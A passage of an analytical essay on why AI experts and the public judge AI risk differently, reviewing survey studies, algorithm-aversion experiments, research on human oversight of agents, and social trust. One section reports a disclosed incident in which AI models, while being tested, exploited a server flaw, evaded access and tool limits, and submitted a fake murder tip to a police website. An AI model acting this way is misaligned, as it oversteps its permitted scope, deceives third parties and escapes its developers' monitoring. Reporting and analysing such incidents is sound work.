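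Some evidence also supports unfamiliarity as an explanation. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers 64 studies of AI built for particular tasks, lists familiarity, trust and privacy among the main influences on how risky people think AI is. It also found little systematic research on how these perceptions form. But in Pew's surveys, public worry rose sharply in the year after ChatGPT came out and had not fallen back a year later. If unfamiliarity were the chief cause, worry should have fallen as people got used to chatbots. It could still be the chief cause, because familiarity might reassure individual users while news about more powerful systems alarms everyone. Even so, the trend makes it unlikely that the public will come to share the experts' view simply by getting used to AI.

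### People who worry about AI also worry about speeding

Averages for "the public" combine very different views. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) divided the public into groups using 5,255 responses to Pew's August 2024 survey, which also supplied the public side of Pew's comparison with experts. Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer. A computer then searches for the groups that best reproduce the survey answers.

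Rafe and colleagues used nine questions. Six asked how concerned people were about particular harms, such as biased decisions and job losses, and three asked about excitement, regulation and whether they would ever trust AI with important decisions. They settled on four groups:

| Group | Share of adults | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 43% | Very concerned about each harm; about two-thirds distrust AI with important decisions |
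| Extreme Alarm | 29% | The highest concern of any group |
| Moderate Skeptics | 18% | Somewhat concerned; many unsure about trust and regulation |
| AI Ambivalent | 11% | Little agreement on the harms; the most excited and the most trusting |

In the last group, which makes up about one in ten American adults, 44 per cent were more excited than concerned about AI, close to the 47 per cent among Pew's experts.

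The researchers' choice of four groups was partly a matter of judgment. The statistical fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most they tried, but they settled on four because the improvements were getting smaller and a fifth group would have been tiny. Three of the four groups also differ mainly in whether they are somewhat, very or extremely worried, so they may be levels on a single scale of worry rather than distinct kinds of people.

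Rafe and colleagues describe AI as typically new and hard to control, but they take this from earlier writing on risk, and none of the nine questions measured it. Their most useful finding for the dread explanation is that the more worried a group was about AI, the more serious it considered speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on local roads. Speeding is neither new nor mysterious, so AI's unfamiliarity can't be why the same people worry about both.

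Rafe and colleagues prefer an explanation from the Cultural Theory of Risk, which holds that people's worldviews shape what they fear across many hazards. A simpler explanation is that some people choose the strongest answer to every question. Either way, part of the worry about AI that surveys record isn't specific to AI. The analysis didn't include experts, so nobody has shown whether they differ from the public in this respect. If experts were also less worried about speeding, some of the gap over AI would have to do with the sort of people who become AI researchers.

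In the one exception to this pattern, whether people thought AI drove better than humans depended on how much they trusted AI, not on how worried they were about it, so worry about AI is evidently not just a lack of trust in it.

### Do warnings of catastrophe drive the worry?

Catastrophic potential is central to dread risk, so if dread explains public worry about AI, disaster scenarios should worry people a lot. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants saw headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

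The catastrophe headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less worried about biased decisions, job losses and other present problems, which still worried them much more. In the German ratings, the public also saw more personal risk in criminals misusing AI (68) and in AI supervising people's private lives (67) than in AI destroying humanity (42).

Worry about losing a job to AI can still involve dread, since the loss would be involuntary and hard to control, but it differs from the fear of mass death that made nuclear power stand out in the 1970s. A government that treated public concern about AI as a reaction to apocalyptic headlines would misunderstand most of it.

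Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are a good test of whether talk of future disaster distracts people from present harms. Because participants were randomly assigned, the increase in fear can be attributed to the headlines. But the experiments don't show that such headlines caused the gap between experts and the public. Experts read about catastrophe too, perhaps more often, so a researcher would have to show both groups the same headlines and compare how much each group's fear changed.

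### What a direct test would need

In a direct test, experts and the public would judge the same few systems, described in enough detail that everyone pictured the same thing. The question would describe "software that stops your payment unless an official objects by Friday", for example, rather than "AI in welfare". Other versions of the question could give the same software more or less authority. For each system, participants would rate dread, novelty, control, catastrophic potential, and how well they and scientists understand it. They would also rate the likelihood and severity of harm separately, as well as the risk to themselves and to others.

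The number of experts who answer each question matters more than the total number surveyed. Around 140 experts would need to rate each system to reduce the margin of error for each average to about 10 points on the Aachen scale. The Aachen team's 119 would almost have been enough if they had all rated the same dozen statements. The experts should also come from a defined list, as Pew's did, and the analysis should compare them with members of the public of similar age, gender and education. A few questions about speeding or smoking would show whether the experts are calmer about risks in general or only about AI.

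Such a survey could refute the dread explanation, which makes three predictions. The public should dread these systems more than experts do. Within each group, people who dread a system more should think it riskier. And most of the gap in perceived risk should disappear when researchers compare experts and members of the public who dread a system equally. Researchers could test the unfamiliarity explanation in the same three ways.

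Passing those tests would not show whether dread makes people think a system is dangerous or the reverse. An experiment could help separate the two by changing one quality at a time. Researchers might tell half the experts and half the public that a claimant can have the software's decision reversed within a day, while keeping the stated error rate the same for everyone. If the public's risk ratings then fell much further than the experts', lack of control would be a plausible explanation for part of the gap. If both fell equally, control would matter to both groups but would not explain why they disagree.

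## Why does human control matter so much to people?

A claimant whose benefit office uses software to stop payments might want to opt out of the scheme, have an official overrule the software, or have the government scrap it. The first would give control to the claimant, the second to the official, and the third to the government. Pollsters who ask about keeping AI under human control rarely specify which kind they mean.

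### Opting out, overruling and scrapping

Control over exposure is a person's power to decide whether a system may act on her. Operator control is the power of whoever runs the system to correct, pause or stop it. Public control is a society's power to use a court, parliament or regulator to take away a system's authority to act on its own.

Suppose the software wrongly refuses 20 claims a month. A claimant who can insist that an official decide the claim avoids the software's errors, though not the official's. If staff catch 15 of the 20 refusals before they take effect, the software harms five people a month. If staff catch none but a court ends the scheme after one year instead of five, the software wrongly refuses 240 claims instead of 1,200. All three kinds of control are therefore good reasons to rate the risk lower, even if the software never improves.

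Control can also lower perceived risk without lowering the danger. A person may feel safe because she could opt out, but never learn enough about the system to know when she should. Sjöberg's Swedish respondents seem to have felt something like this about information technology.

When people can control their own exposure to AI agents, they often refuse it. The technology site Android Authority asked its readers whether they would give an AI agent full access to their computer. Horne (2026) reports in *Survey reveals where most of you draw the line* that 43 per cent refused for security reasons and another 27 per cent weren't interested. A quarter would allow it with proper security. Readers chose whether to vote, so the percentages are weak evidence about the wider public.

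A developer may feel more in control of the software than the claimant does. She can read its logs, narrow its permissions and restore last week's version, so she may see a mistake as something to fix, while the claimant only gets a letter with the decision. This could partly explain why Pew's experts were more comfortable than the public with the control they had over AI. It probably isn't the whole reason, because most of those experts were academics, who presumably couldn't alter the systems that companies and governments run.

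### People give up on an algorithm that errs

Much of the experimental evidence on control comes from research on forecasting. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could earn money from accurate forecasts. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. They could base their pay on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model that used the same information.

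Before choosing, some participants watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each one, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both, and some did neither. The model was better than the participants, but far from perfect. People who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat their own forecasts. Their average confidence in the model was about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

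The pattern also appeared when participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task in which the model made about half as much error as people did. In one experiment on this task, the drop among people who had seen the model outperform people was small enough to be due to chance, but a larger repeat confirmed it.

People also turned away from the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so vanity doesn't fully explain their choice either. It was reasonable for them to lose some confidence in the model, because the researchers had described it as sophisticated and its forecasts were then off by more than 20 percentiles on average. But many participants who were equally confident in the model and the human still chose the human.

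### A very small adjustment is enough

People may dislike algorithms because they can't step in when one seems to be going wrong. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) tested this by letting some participants change a model's forecasts. The 288 people in the first experiment predicted students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and the researchers told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose the model, compared with 76 per cent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

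A later experiment with 816 people varied the size of the permitted change.

| Permitted change to each forecast | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

People who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to two percentiles moved them by only 1.3 on average. Even the full two percentiles can do very little about a typical error of 17.5. These people still earned more than those who couldn't adjust anything, because more of them relied on the model.

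Greater freedom sometimes removed this benefit. In the airline task, participants who could overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount did no better than those who had to accept or reject the model entirely. In a final experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more forgiving of the model's errors.

These results should worry anyone who designs safeguards, because if people respond to having some control but hardly notice how much, an agency could win acceptance with a control that protects nobody. For example, it might let officials change the date of a refusal letter but not cancel the refusal. It is unclear whether claimants would be as easily satisfied. The participants could adjust the forecasts that set their own pay, but a claimant could not use a control given to an official.

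### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg and colleagues, who found that laypeople often give more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's, measured that weight with a simple formula:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice, 163 pounds. On average, they moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when the researchers attributed it to an algorithm, and 30% of the way when they attributed it to other people.

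The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments either preferred the model or were indifferent before they had seen any errors. Logg and colleagues studied people who had also seen no errors, and found that 88 per cent chose the algorithm over another participant's judgement, but only 66 per cent chose it over their own.

They used the airline task for this, so their 66 per cent can be compared with the 47 per cent who accepted an unchangeable model in one of the adjustment experiments. In that experiment, the researchers had told participants the model's average error. Perhaps merely hearing that an algorithm makes errors discourages some people from using it, though the samples and the number of forecasts also differed.

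Whether people prefer AI or humans also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't seem to need personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales but not for diagnosing skin cancer, even though AI is at least as good as people at both. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each of the 163 studies and how personal the task was, but the original participants may have seen some tasks differently.

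MIT Sloan points out that two people can disagree about the same system. A recruiter may think that ranking CVs is impersonal work that AI does better, while an applicant thinks her CV deserves individual attention. The recruiter also has more control, and can ignore a ranking that the applicant may never see.

Aversion to AI also seems to be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was close to zero in the most recent years, particularly when people judged AI's competence, and smaller in more realistic studies. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business, perhaps because mistakes there are harder to undo. The two reviews' findings differ on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative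 responses to AI with a physical body, while *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that where people preferred AI, the preference was stronger for robots than for software.

Most of the forecasting experiments let participants choose whether to rely on the algorithm. Welfare claimants and job applicants usually have no such choice, and the evidence on people in their position is mixed. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), an American law article, reports that consumers preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about themselves in a range of typical scenarios, especially if it offered a practical advantage. The welfare claimants Dong and colleagues surveyed were more reluctant than other people to let AI decide. Both findings could be right if people welcome an algorithm for a loan, where they can try another lender, but resist it for a benefit with only one provider. Nobody seems to have tested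 this directly.

Some people will not change their minds, whatever controls they are offered. *Do people like algorithms?* reports that at least a third of the people surveyed clearly preferred either a human or an algorithm, and brief information didn't change their preference. Many of the others responded to a short description of the data an algorithm used.

### Confidence in the doctor

Patients can't adjust a hospital's software, so any sense of control has to come from somebody else. In *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026) analysed answers from 3,915 members of a panel representing the Dutch population. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents tended to agree that more automated decision-making in healthcare would be risky (4.8). They were less inclined to think it would be helpful (3.5) or fairer (3.1).

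Respondents who were more confident that doctors could tell AI-generated content from human content were more likely to see automated decisions as helpful and fair. Westerbeek and colleagues treat this confidence as a sign that people think doctors can oversee the systems. They conclude that these judgments depend more on trust in health professionals than on trust in the technology.

The data support a weaker conclusion, that confidence in doctors is only slightly linked to favorable views of automated decisions. People whose confidence in doctors was one standard deviation (about 1.5 points) above average rated automated decisions only about 0.2 points higher on both helpfulness and fairness. Familiarity with AI was more strongly linked to helpfulness ratings than confidence in doctors was. The survey also didn't directly measure trust in the technology, so it can't be compared with trust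 in doctors.

People can recognise that a computer wrote something without noticing that it is wrong. A doctor may know that a recommendation came from software and still follow it to the patient's harm. The survey also asked everything at one time, so people who are generally optimistic about healthcare may have given favourable answers throughout.

The study reports no association between confidence in doctors and perceived risk. A patient may find a decision fairer because a doctor is involved and still think automation is just as dangerous.

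### How people supervise agents

When people use AI agents for their own work, they can choose how closely to watch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for the change in supervision among users of its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Meanwhile, interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among new users to around 9 per cent among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

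Anthropic suggests that experienced users actively monitor the agent and stop it when something goes wrong. But its data have other possible explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have changed the setting because it annoyed them. People who don't stop to approve each step may also have longer turns, which leave more time for an interruption. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Experienced users still let about nine turns in ten run uninterrupted.

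Users often interrupted agents for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less seems to have been a sensible response to the agent's better work, though Anthropic used Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded.

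Claude Code also returns some decisions to the user by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but it doesn't protect the user from mistakes the agent makes with confidence.

These habits may not carry over to welfare or medicine. Nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic examined across its customers' systems were in software engineering, where people can test the result before using it. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible. Many organisations also still let agents take only a few steps on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

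Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules. But Yan's experiment gives the company's argument some independent support, because people often approved overreaching actions when the agent asked.

### How often do overseers miss mistakes?

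People who want a human in charge usually assume that the human will notice when something is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects and remained highly confident. They tended to run general checks instead of tests that could have exposed the particular fault, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it.

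In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another began checking more carefully only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. An official with the same habits might miss the mistake in the case of the woman whose cousin lent her money. The deposit is real and the arithmetic is correct, so nothing on the official's screen would look wrong.

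Overseers may also let the machine talk them out of the right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. The participants always had the final say. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the figures were 48 per cent for the wrong chatbot and 38 per cent for the right one, but the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

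The questions were deliberately hard, and in a trial run people got 47 per cent of them right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. A caseworker who knows benefit law might be harder to mislead. But the experiment fits the research on algorithm aversion, since Dietvorst and colleagues also showed people the true results. People turn away from a machine when they can see its mistakes, sometimes more than they should, but may go on trusting a bad one when its mistakes are hidden from them.

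Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. People who face constant requests for permission stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. People who see the machine's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. And the more work a system takes over, the less its operator practices the skills needed to step in, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to make people pause at important points, and employers to rotate overseers and keep their skills in use. The paper argues for these changes more than it tests them, and it draws partly on research into older kinds of automation.

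Human involvement can still improve results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents working with people did better than agents working alone, partly because people can supply context and preferences that the agent lacks. An official who phones the applicant to ask about the loan adds information the software didn't have, but one who only rereads the software's summary probably doesn't.

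Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. An agency that compared only the systems' accuracy could hire too few reviewers.

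### Someone to answer for the decision

Defenders of human control can reply that it is meant to provide accountability as well as catch errors. A named official can explain a refusal, answer for it and hear an appeal. The wish for accountability that NatCen found in Britain doesn't depend on how many mistakes humans catch.

But accountability does little good if the person who answers for a decision had no real chance to change it. An official who has a few seconds for each refusal can be blamed for missing the cousin's loan, but she could hardly have found out about it. Blaming her might protect the managers who chose the software and set her workload. Holding the managers responsible would be fairer, and they are better placed to prevent the next mistake.

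Letting people appeal has a practical advantage over requiring approval in advance. The person who approves a refusal usually sees what the software saw, while the person who hears an appeal also learns what the claimant knows. Successful appeals give the agency the kind of feedback that Jones and colleagues' participants needed to tell a good adviser from a bad one.

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that people challenge. If a claimant believes a mistaken decision letter, or is too ill to dispute it, the mistake is not counted in the appeal figures. An official who reads the software's reasons before the claimant's may also lean towards the original decision. A successful appeal can restore a claimant's payments, but not always the flat she lost while she waited. An appeal after the use of lethal force would come too late.

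An agency can let software make decisions without a person's approval and still let people appeal to a human official. People who mainly want mistakes corrected might accept this for decisions that are easy to reverse, as long as the official hearing the appeal has the time and power to deal with it. It would not satisfy those who object to a machine having that power at all.

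## How does trust in companies and governments shape the disagreement?

A right of appeal helps a claimant only if the agency reads her appeal properly. She cannot check whether it does, or check the software, so she has to judge the people responsible for both: the officials who run the scheme, the company that wrote the program and the regulator that oversees them. Psychologists call her willingness to rely on them social trust. If experts had more of it than the public, that could explain why they see less risk in the same AI system.

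### Good intentions and good work

Trust in people's values is the belief that they want the right things, while confidence in their competence is the belief that they can deliver them. One agency might want to pay everyone who is eligible but buy software that mistakenly counts loans as income. Another might run excellent software to cut spending on benefits. Better testing would fix the first agency's mistakes, but it would only make the second more efficient at cutting spending.

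People can also trust a system without trusting its maker or regulator. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed responses from 1,099 American adults to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, conducted from May to July 2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 3.1 for governments, 3.4 for companies and 4.0 for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Differences in question wording may account for some of the gap between the technology and the institutions.

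Respondents also tended to agree that governments have the power to enforce AI regulation effectively (4.8). Many presumably had low trust in governments because they doubted that governments would use this power well, not mainly because they thought governments lacked it.

### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Slovic argued in the early 1990s that trust is much easier to lose than to gain. He gave students invented news items about how a nuclear power plant was managed and asked how much each would change their trust. Bad news, such as officials falsifying safety records, changed it more than good news did. He pointed out that an accident is a visible event that happens at a specific time, while years of safe operation rarely make the news.

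Some asymmetry is reasonable even for someone who weighs evidence perfectly. Suppose a claimant thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an agency is careful. She expects a careful agency to have a serious failure in 5 per cent of years and a careless one to have a failure in half of them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new estimate after a year without a failure:

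0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.88

After a year with a failure, it gives:

0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.29

A good year raises her estimate by 8 points, and a bad one lowers it by 51. After the bad year, she would need four good ones in a row to be 80 per cent sure again.

Sjöberg accepts that Slovic may be right but doesn't think he proved it. The students gave their own theories of how trust works, which naturally agreed with common sense. People who already trust an institution may also explain bad news away. Bullock and colleagues cite research by Cvetkovich and others in which people who trusted an industry took a more favourable view of new information about it. An accident may therefore do less damage to a trusted company than Slovic's argument implies, while a distrusted company may get little credit for behaving well.

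### How much of perceived risk does trust explain?

In a study published in 2000, the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked students about a range of hazards. When students knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities in charge of it saw less risk and more benefit. Trust made no detectable difference for hazards the students knew a lot about. Most people know little about how AI agents work, so trust should matter a good deal in how they judge AI.

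Sjöberg thinks psychologists have exaggerated the role of trust. He reports that it typically explains only about 10 per cent of the variation in perceived risk, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.3. An earlier study by Siegrist found a much stronger link, but Sjöberg attributes this to the format of the questions. Siegrist measured both trust and perceived risk by asking people how far they agreed with statements, and similar questions can produce similar answers for reasons that have nothing to do with trust.

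One reply, based on Siegrist and Cvetkovich's result, is that trust may matter only for unfamiliar hazards. The average correlation across many hazards would then be low but wouldn't reveal much about AI. Another possible reply is that crude questions hide real relationships. If half of the variation in each set of answers is random noise, a true correlation of −0.63 will appear as −0.32, and the shared variation will appear to be 10 per cent instead of 40. Researchers can reduce the noise by asking several questions about each subject, but that brings back the danger of similar wording.

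The AIMS figures for AI are close to Sjöberg's. Perceived risk correlated at −0.39 with trust in AI companies, which accounts for 15 per cent of the variation, and at −0.31 with trust in governments, which accounts for about 10 per cent. The questions about risk and about companies mostly used different answer formats, so Sjöberg's objection to Siegrist's study applies less strongly here.

People can also trust everyone involved in a project and still oppose it. Two small Swedish communities voted against further studies for a nuclear waste repository, and in interviews afterwards, some residents who didn't really distrust the industry, the experts or the authorities still didn't want the waste. Sjöberg suspected that such people doubted science itself. In his later surveys, the belief that science doesn't have all the answers mattered more to perceived risk than distrust of experts or organisations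 did.

That doubt is reasonable with AI because developers can't fully explain why their models act as they do. A claimant could think a company is honest and skilled but still believe nobody understands its system well enough to give it power over her rent.

### Experts distrust the companies too

In Pew's 2024 surveys, AI experts were only slightly more trusting than the public. Among the public, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 55 per cent of experts. For the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, the figures were 62 and 53 per cent. Experts who worked for companies had more confidence in them than academic experts did. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a later poll, from September, in which nearly three in four Americans said that tech firms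 weren't doing enough to prevent harm.

By a rough calculation, such a small difference in trust could explain little of the disagreement over risk. If confidence in companies follows a bell curve, the difference between 59 and 55 per cent is about 0.1 standard deviations. Multiplying this by the AIMS correlation of −0.39 suggests that the experts' extra trust would lower their perceived risk by about 0.04 standard deviations. In the Aachen survey, the experts rated personal risk about half a standard deviation lower than the public did. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so 0.04 could easily be wrong. But even if the true figure were three times as large, trust in companies would explain only about a quarter of the gap.

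The calculation assumes that distrust affects both groups in the same way, which may be false. If Siegrist and Cvetkovich are right, a member of the public who distrusts a company knows little else about its product and will see it as dangerous. An expert who distrusts the company just as much can rely on what she knows about the product. Equal distrust could therefore lead the two groups to disagree about the risk. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI. The explanation is more plausible for models that anyone can download and examine than for a company's private systems, which an academic can't inspect either.

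Trust in regulators varies greatly between countries. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, a median of 55 per cent of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but the share ranged from about one in five in Greece to about nine in ten in India. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. People might therefore react differently to the same AI agent depending on whose rules governed it.

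Some of this distrust may come from a general distrust of people rather than from anything about AI, and AI companies can do little to change that. Sjöberg cites a study by Viklund of many hazards in four Western European countries, which found that general trust in people predicted perceived risk better than trust in those managing the particular hazard.

### Who wants AI slowed down?

Bullock and colleagues also found that perceived risk was the best predictor of support both for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, including systems smarter than humans. Among people with the same levels of trust and similar backgrounds, each additional standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for a slowdown and 0.59 more for bans. People who trusted AI companies, or AI itself, were less supportive of a slowdown.

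Bullock and colleagues also conclude that people who trust the government favour regulation, but trust in government by itself had almost no correlation with support for a slowdown (−0.05). People who trust governments tend to trust companies and AI as well, and that goes with less support for a slowdown. Trust in government goes with more support only when comparing people who trust companies and AI to the same degree. Among them, support rises by 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of trust in government. If people came to trust both the government and the AI industry more, support for strict AI rules would grow little.

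The 0.23 also depends on how the researchers measured trust. Two of the three questions they used were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When they used only the question that mentioned trust, the figure fell to 0.09. Support for a slowdown seems to depend more on believing that regulation can work than on trusting the regulators.

These correlations can't show whether distrust makes people see AI as dangerous. Someone may distrust an AI company because she already thinks its product is dangerous, or a dislike of big business may make her distrust the company and think its product is dangerous. Bullock and colleagues found that trust in companies no longer predicted opposition to bans once they took perceived risk into account. That would happen if trust made AI seem safer and bans therefore unnecessary, but also if people's view of the risk determined both their trust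 and their support for bans.

An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers might describe the same fault and the same harm to all participants, but tell some that the company reported the fault within a day and others that it took two months. If participants judged the slower company's system to be riskier, the difference would have to come from their opinion of the company.

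### How a harmless accident can frighten people

The Three Mile Island accident caused no immediate deaths, but Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) report in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that it devastated the company that owned the reactor. They suggest that it may even have made people more worried about chemical plants and genetic engineering. In their view, the wider consequences of an accident often depend less on deaths and injuries than on whether institutions seem able to control the risk, whether someone is to blame and whether the authorities seem to act fairly.

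In their framework, news of an event passes through "stations", such as scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends. Each station passes on only part of what it receives, stresses some details over others and may add a meaning of its own. People then respond, for example by protesting or demanding new rules, and their response has further effects on businesses and governments.

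Stations can also make a danger seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues list smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as serious risks that caused little public concern. Experts can also leave out information. In 1984, when Americans were anxious about chemicals in their food and groundwater, the Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on these two sources of exposure to the pesticide ethylene dibromide. It knew leaded petrol was another significant source, but the public heard about cancer risks from food and water and not from the air.

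Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk that society distorts. This is hard to reconcile with their metaphor of amplification, because nobody can tell whether society has amplified a signal without knowing its original strength. In practice, they start from the experts' estimate while arguing that it is often too narrow. They describe the framework as a beginning rather than a full theory, and it can't yet predict which small accidents will cause an outcry.

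### The false murder tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions into four kinds: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on one of Claude's tools. Anthropic said the impact was minimal and the actions were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

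One of the forms was on a website where people can give the Philadelphia police information about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in the form as a person who might know something about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

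The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it. Most of the delay is therefore a reason to doubt the company's competence at monitoring its models, not its honesty. The last nine days could reflect reluctance, or just the time it took to investigate.

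*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. They also wanted stronger safeguards so that such incidents would not affect city systems "without the city's knowledge". The public mostly depends on AI companies to report their own failures, so a company that hides them may look safer than one that admits them.

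The police said that their own safeguards had limited the harm but did not make the incident less serious. The same behaviour could do real damage on a website with a weaker spam filter, or one that acts on whatever it receives. The incident also showed that an agent could do this for more than two months without its developer noticing. Anthropic evidently saw a problem with its monitoring too, because it turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its security and monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

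How worrying the lapse is depends partly on how many tests Anthropic runs. If it ran a hundred and missed one false submission for ten weeks, its monitoring was probably poor. If it ran millions, even very good monitoring would miss something occasionally, and a single case would be weak evidence of a problem with the monitoring. Most people reading about the tip wouldn't know the number, but an expert might guess that it was large and be less alarmed, even if she trusted Anthropic no more than they did.

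Press coverage also changed the story. Anthropic wrote that it had briefed the White House about the cases involving government agencies, but The Straits Times listed the White House among the organisations affected. Landymore compared the model to an "unscrupulous prankster", which implies a motive that nobody has shown it had. Anthropic's own word for most of the behaviour, "persistence", makes a failure sound almost like a virtue. Anthropic uses it to mean that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

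No pollster is known to have asked the same question before and after the disclosure. The AP-NORC poll in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) came out the day before the disclosure. YouGov surveyed Americans on 13 November, after the disclosure, for *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), but a single poll can't show a change.

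Earlier polls give some reason to doubt that one more incident would have a large effect. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that in early October 46 per cent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably, compared with 42 and 51 per cent a month earlier. Opinion had, if anything, improved, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed misbehaviour by their models in September. Americans were also hearing good news about AI, which may have outweighed the disclosures.

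## Do experts differ from the public because they know more?

Experts trust AI companies barely more than the public does, so trust can't explain most of the gap in how risky the two groups think AI is. Many experts would attribute the gap to their greater knowledge. Experts are also more likely to be men and to earn a living from AI, and either of these could make AI look safer to them regardless of what they know.

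### Nine studies and a group of underwriters

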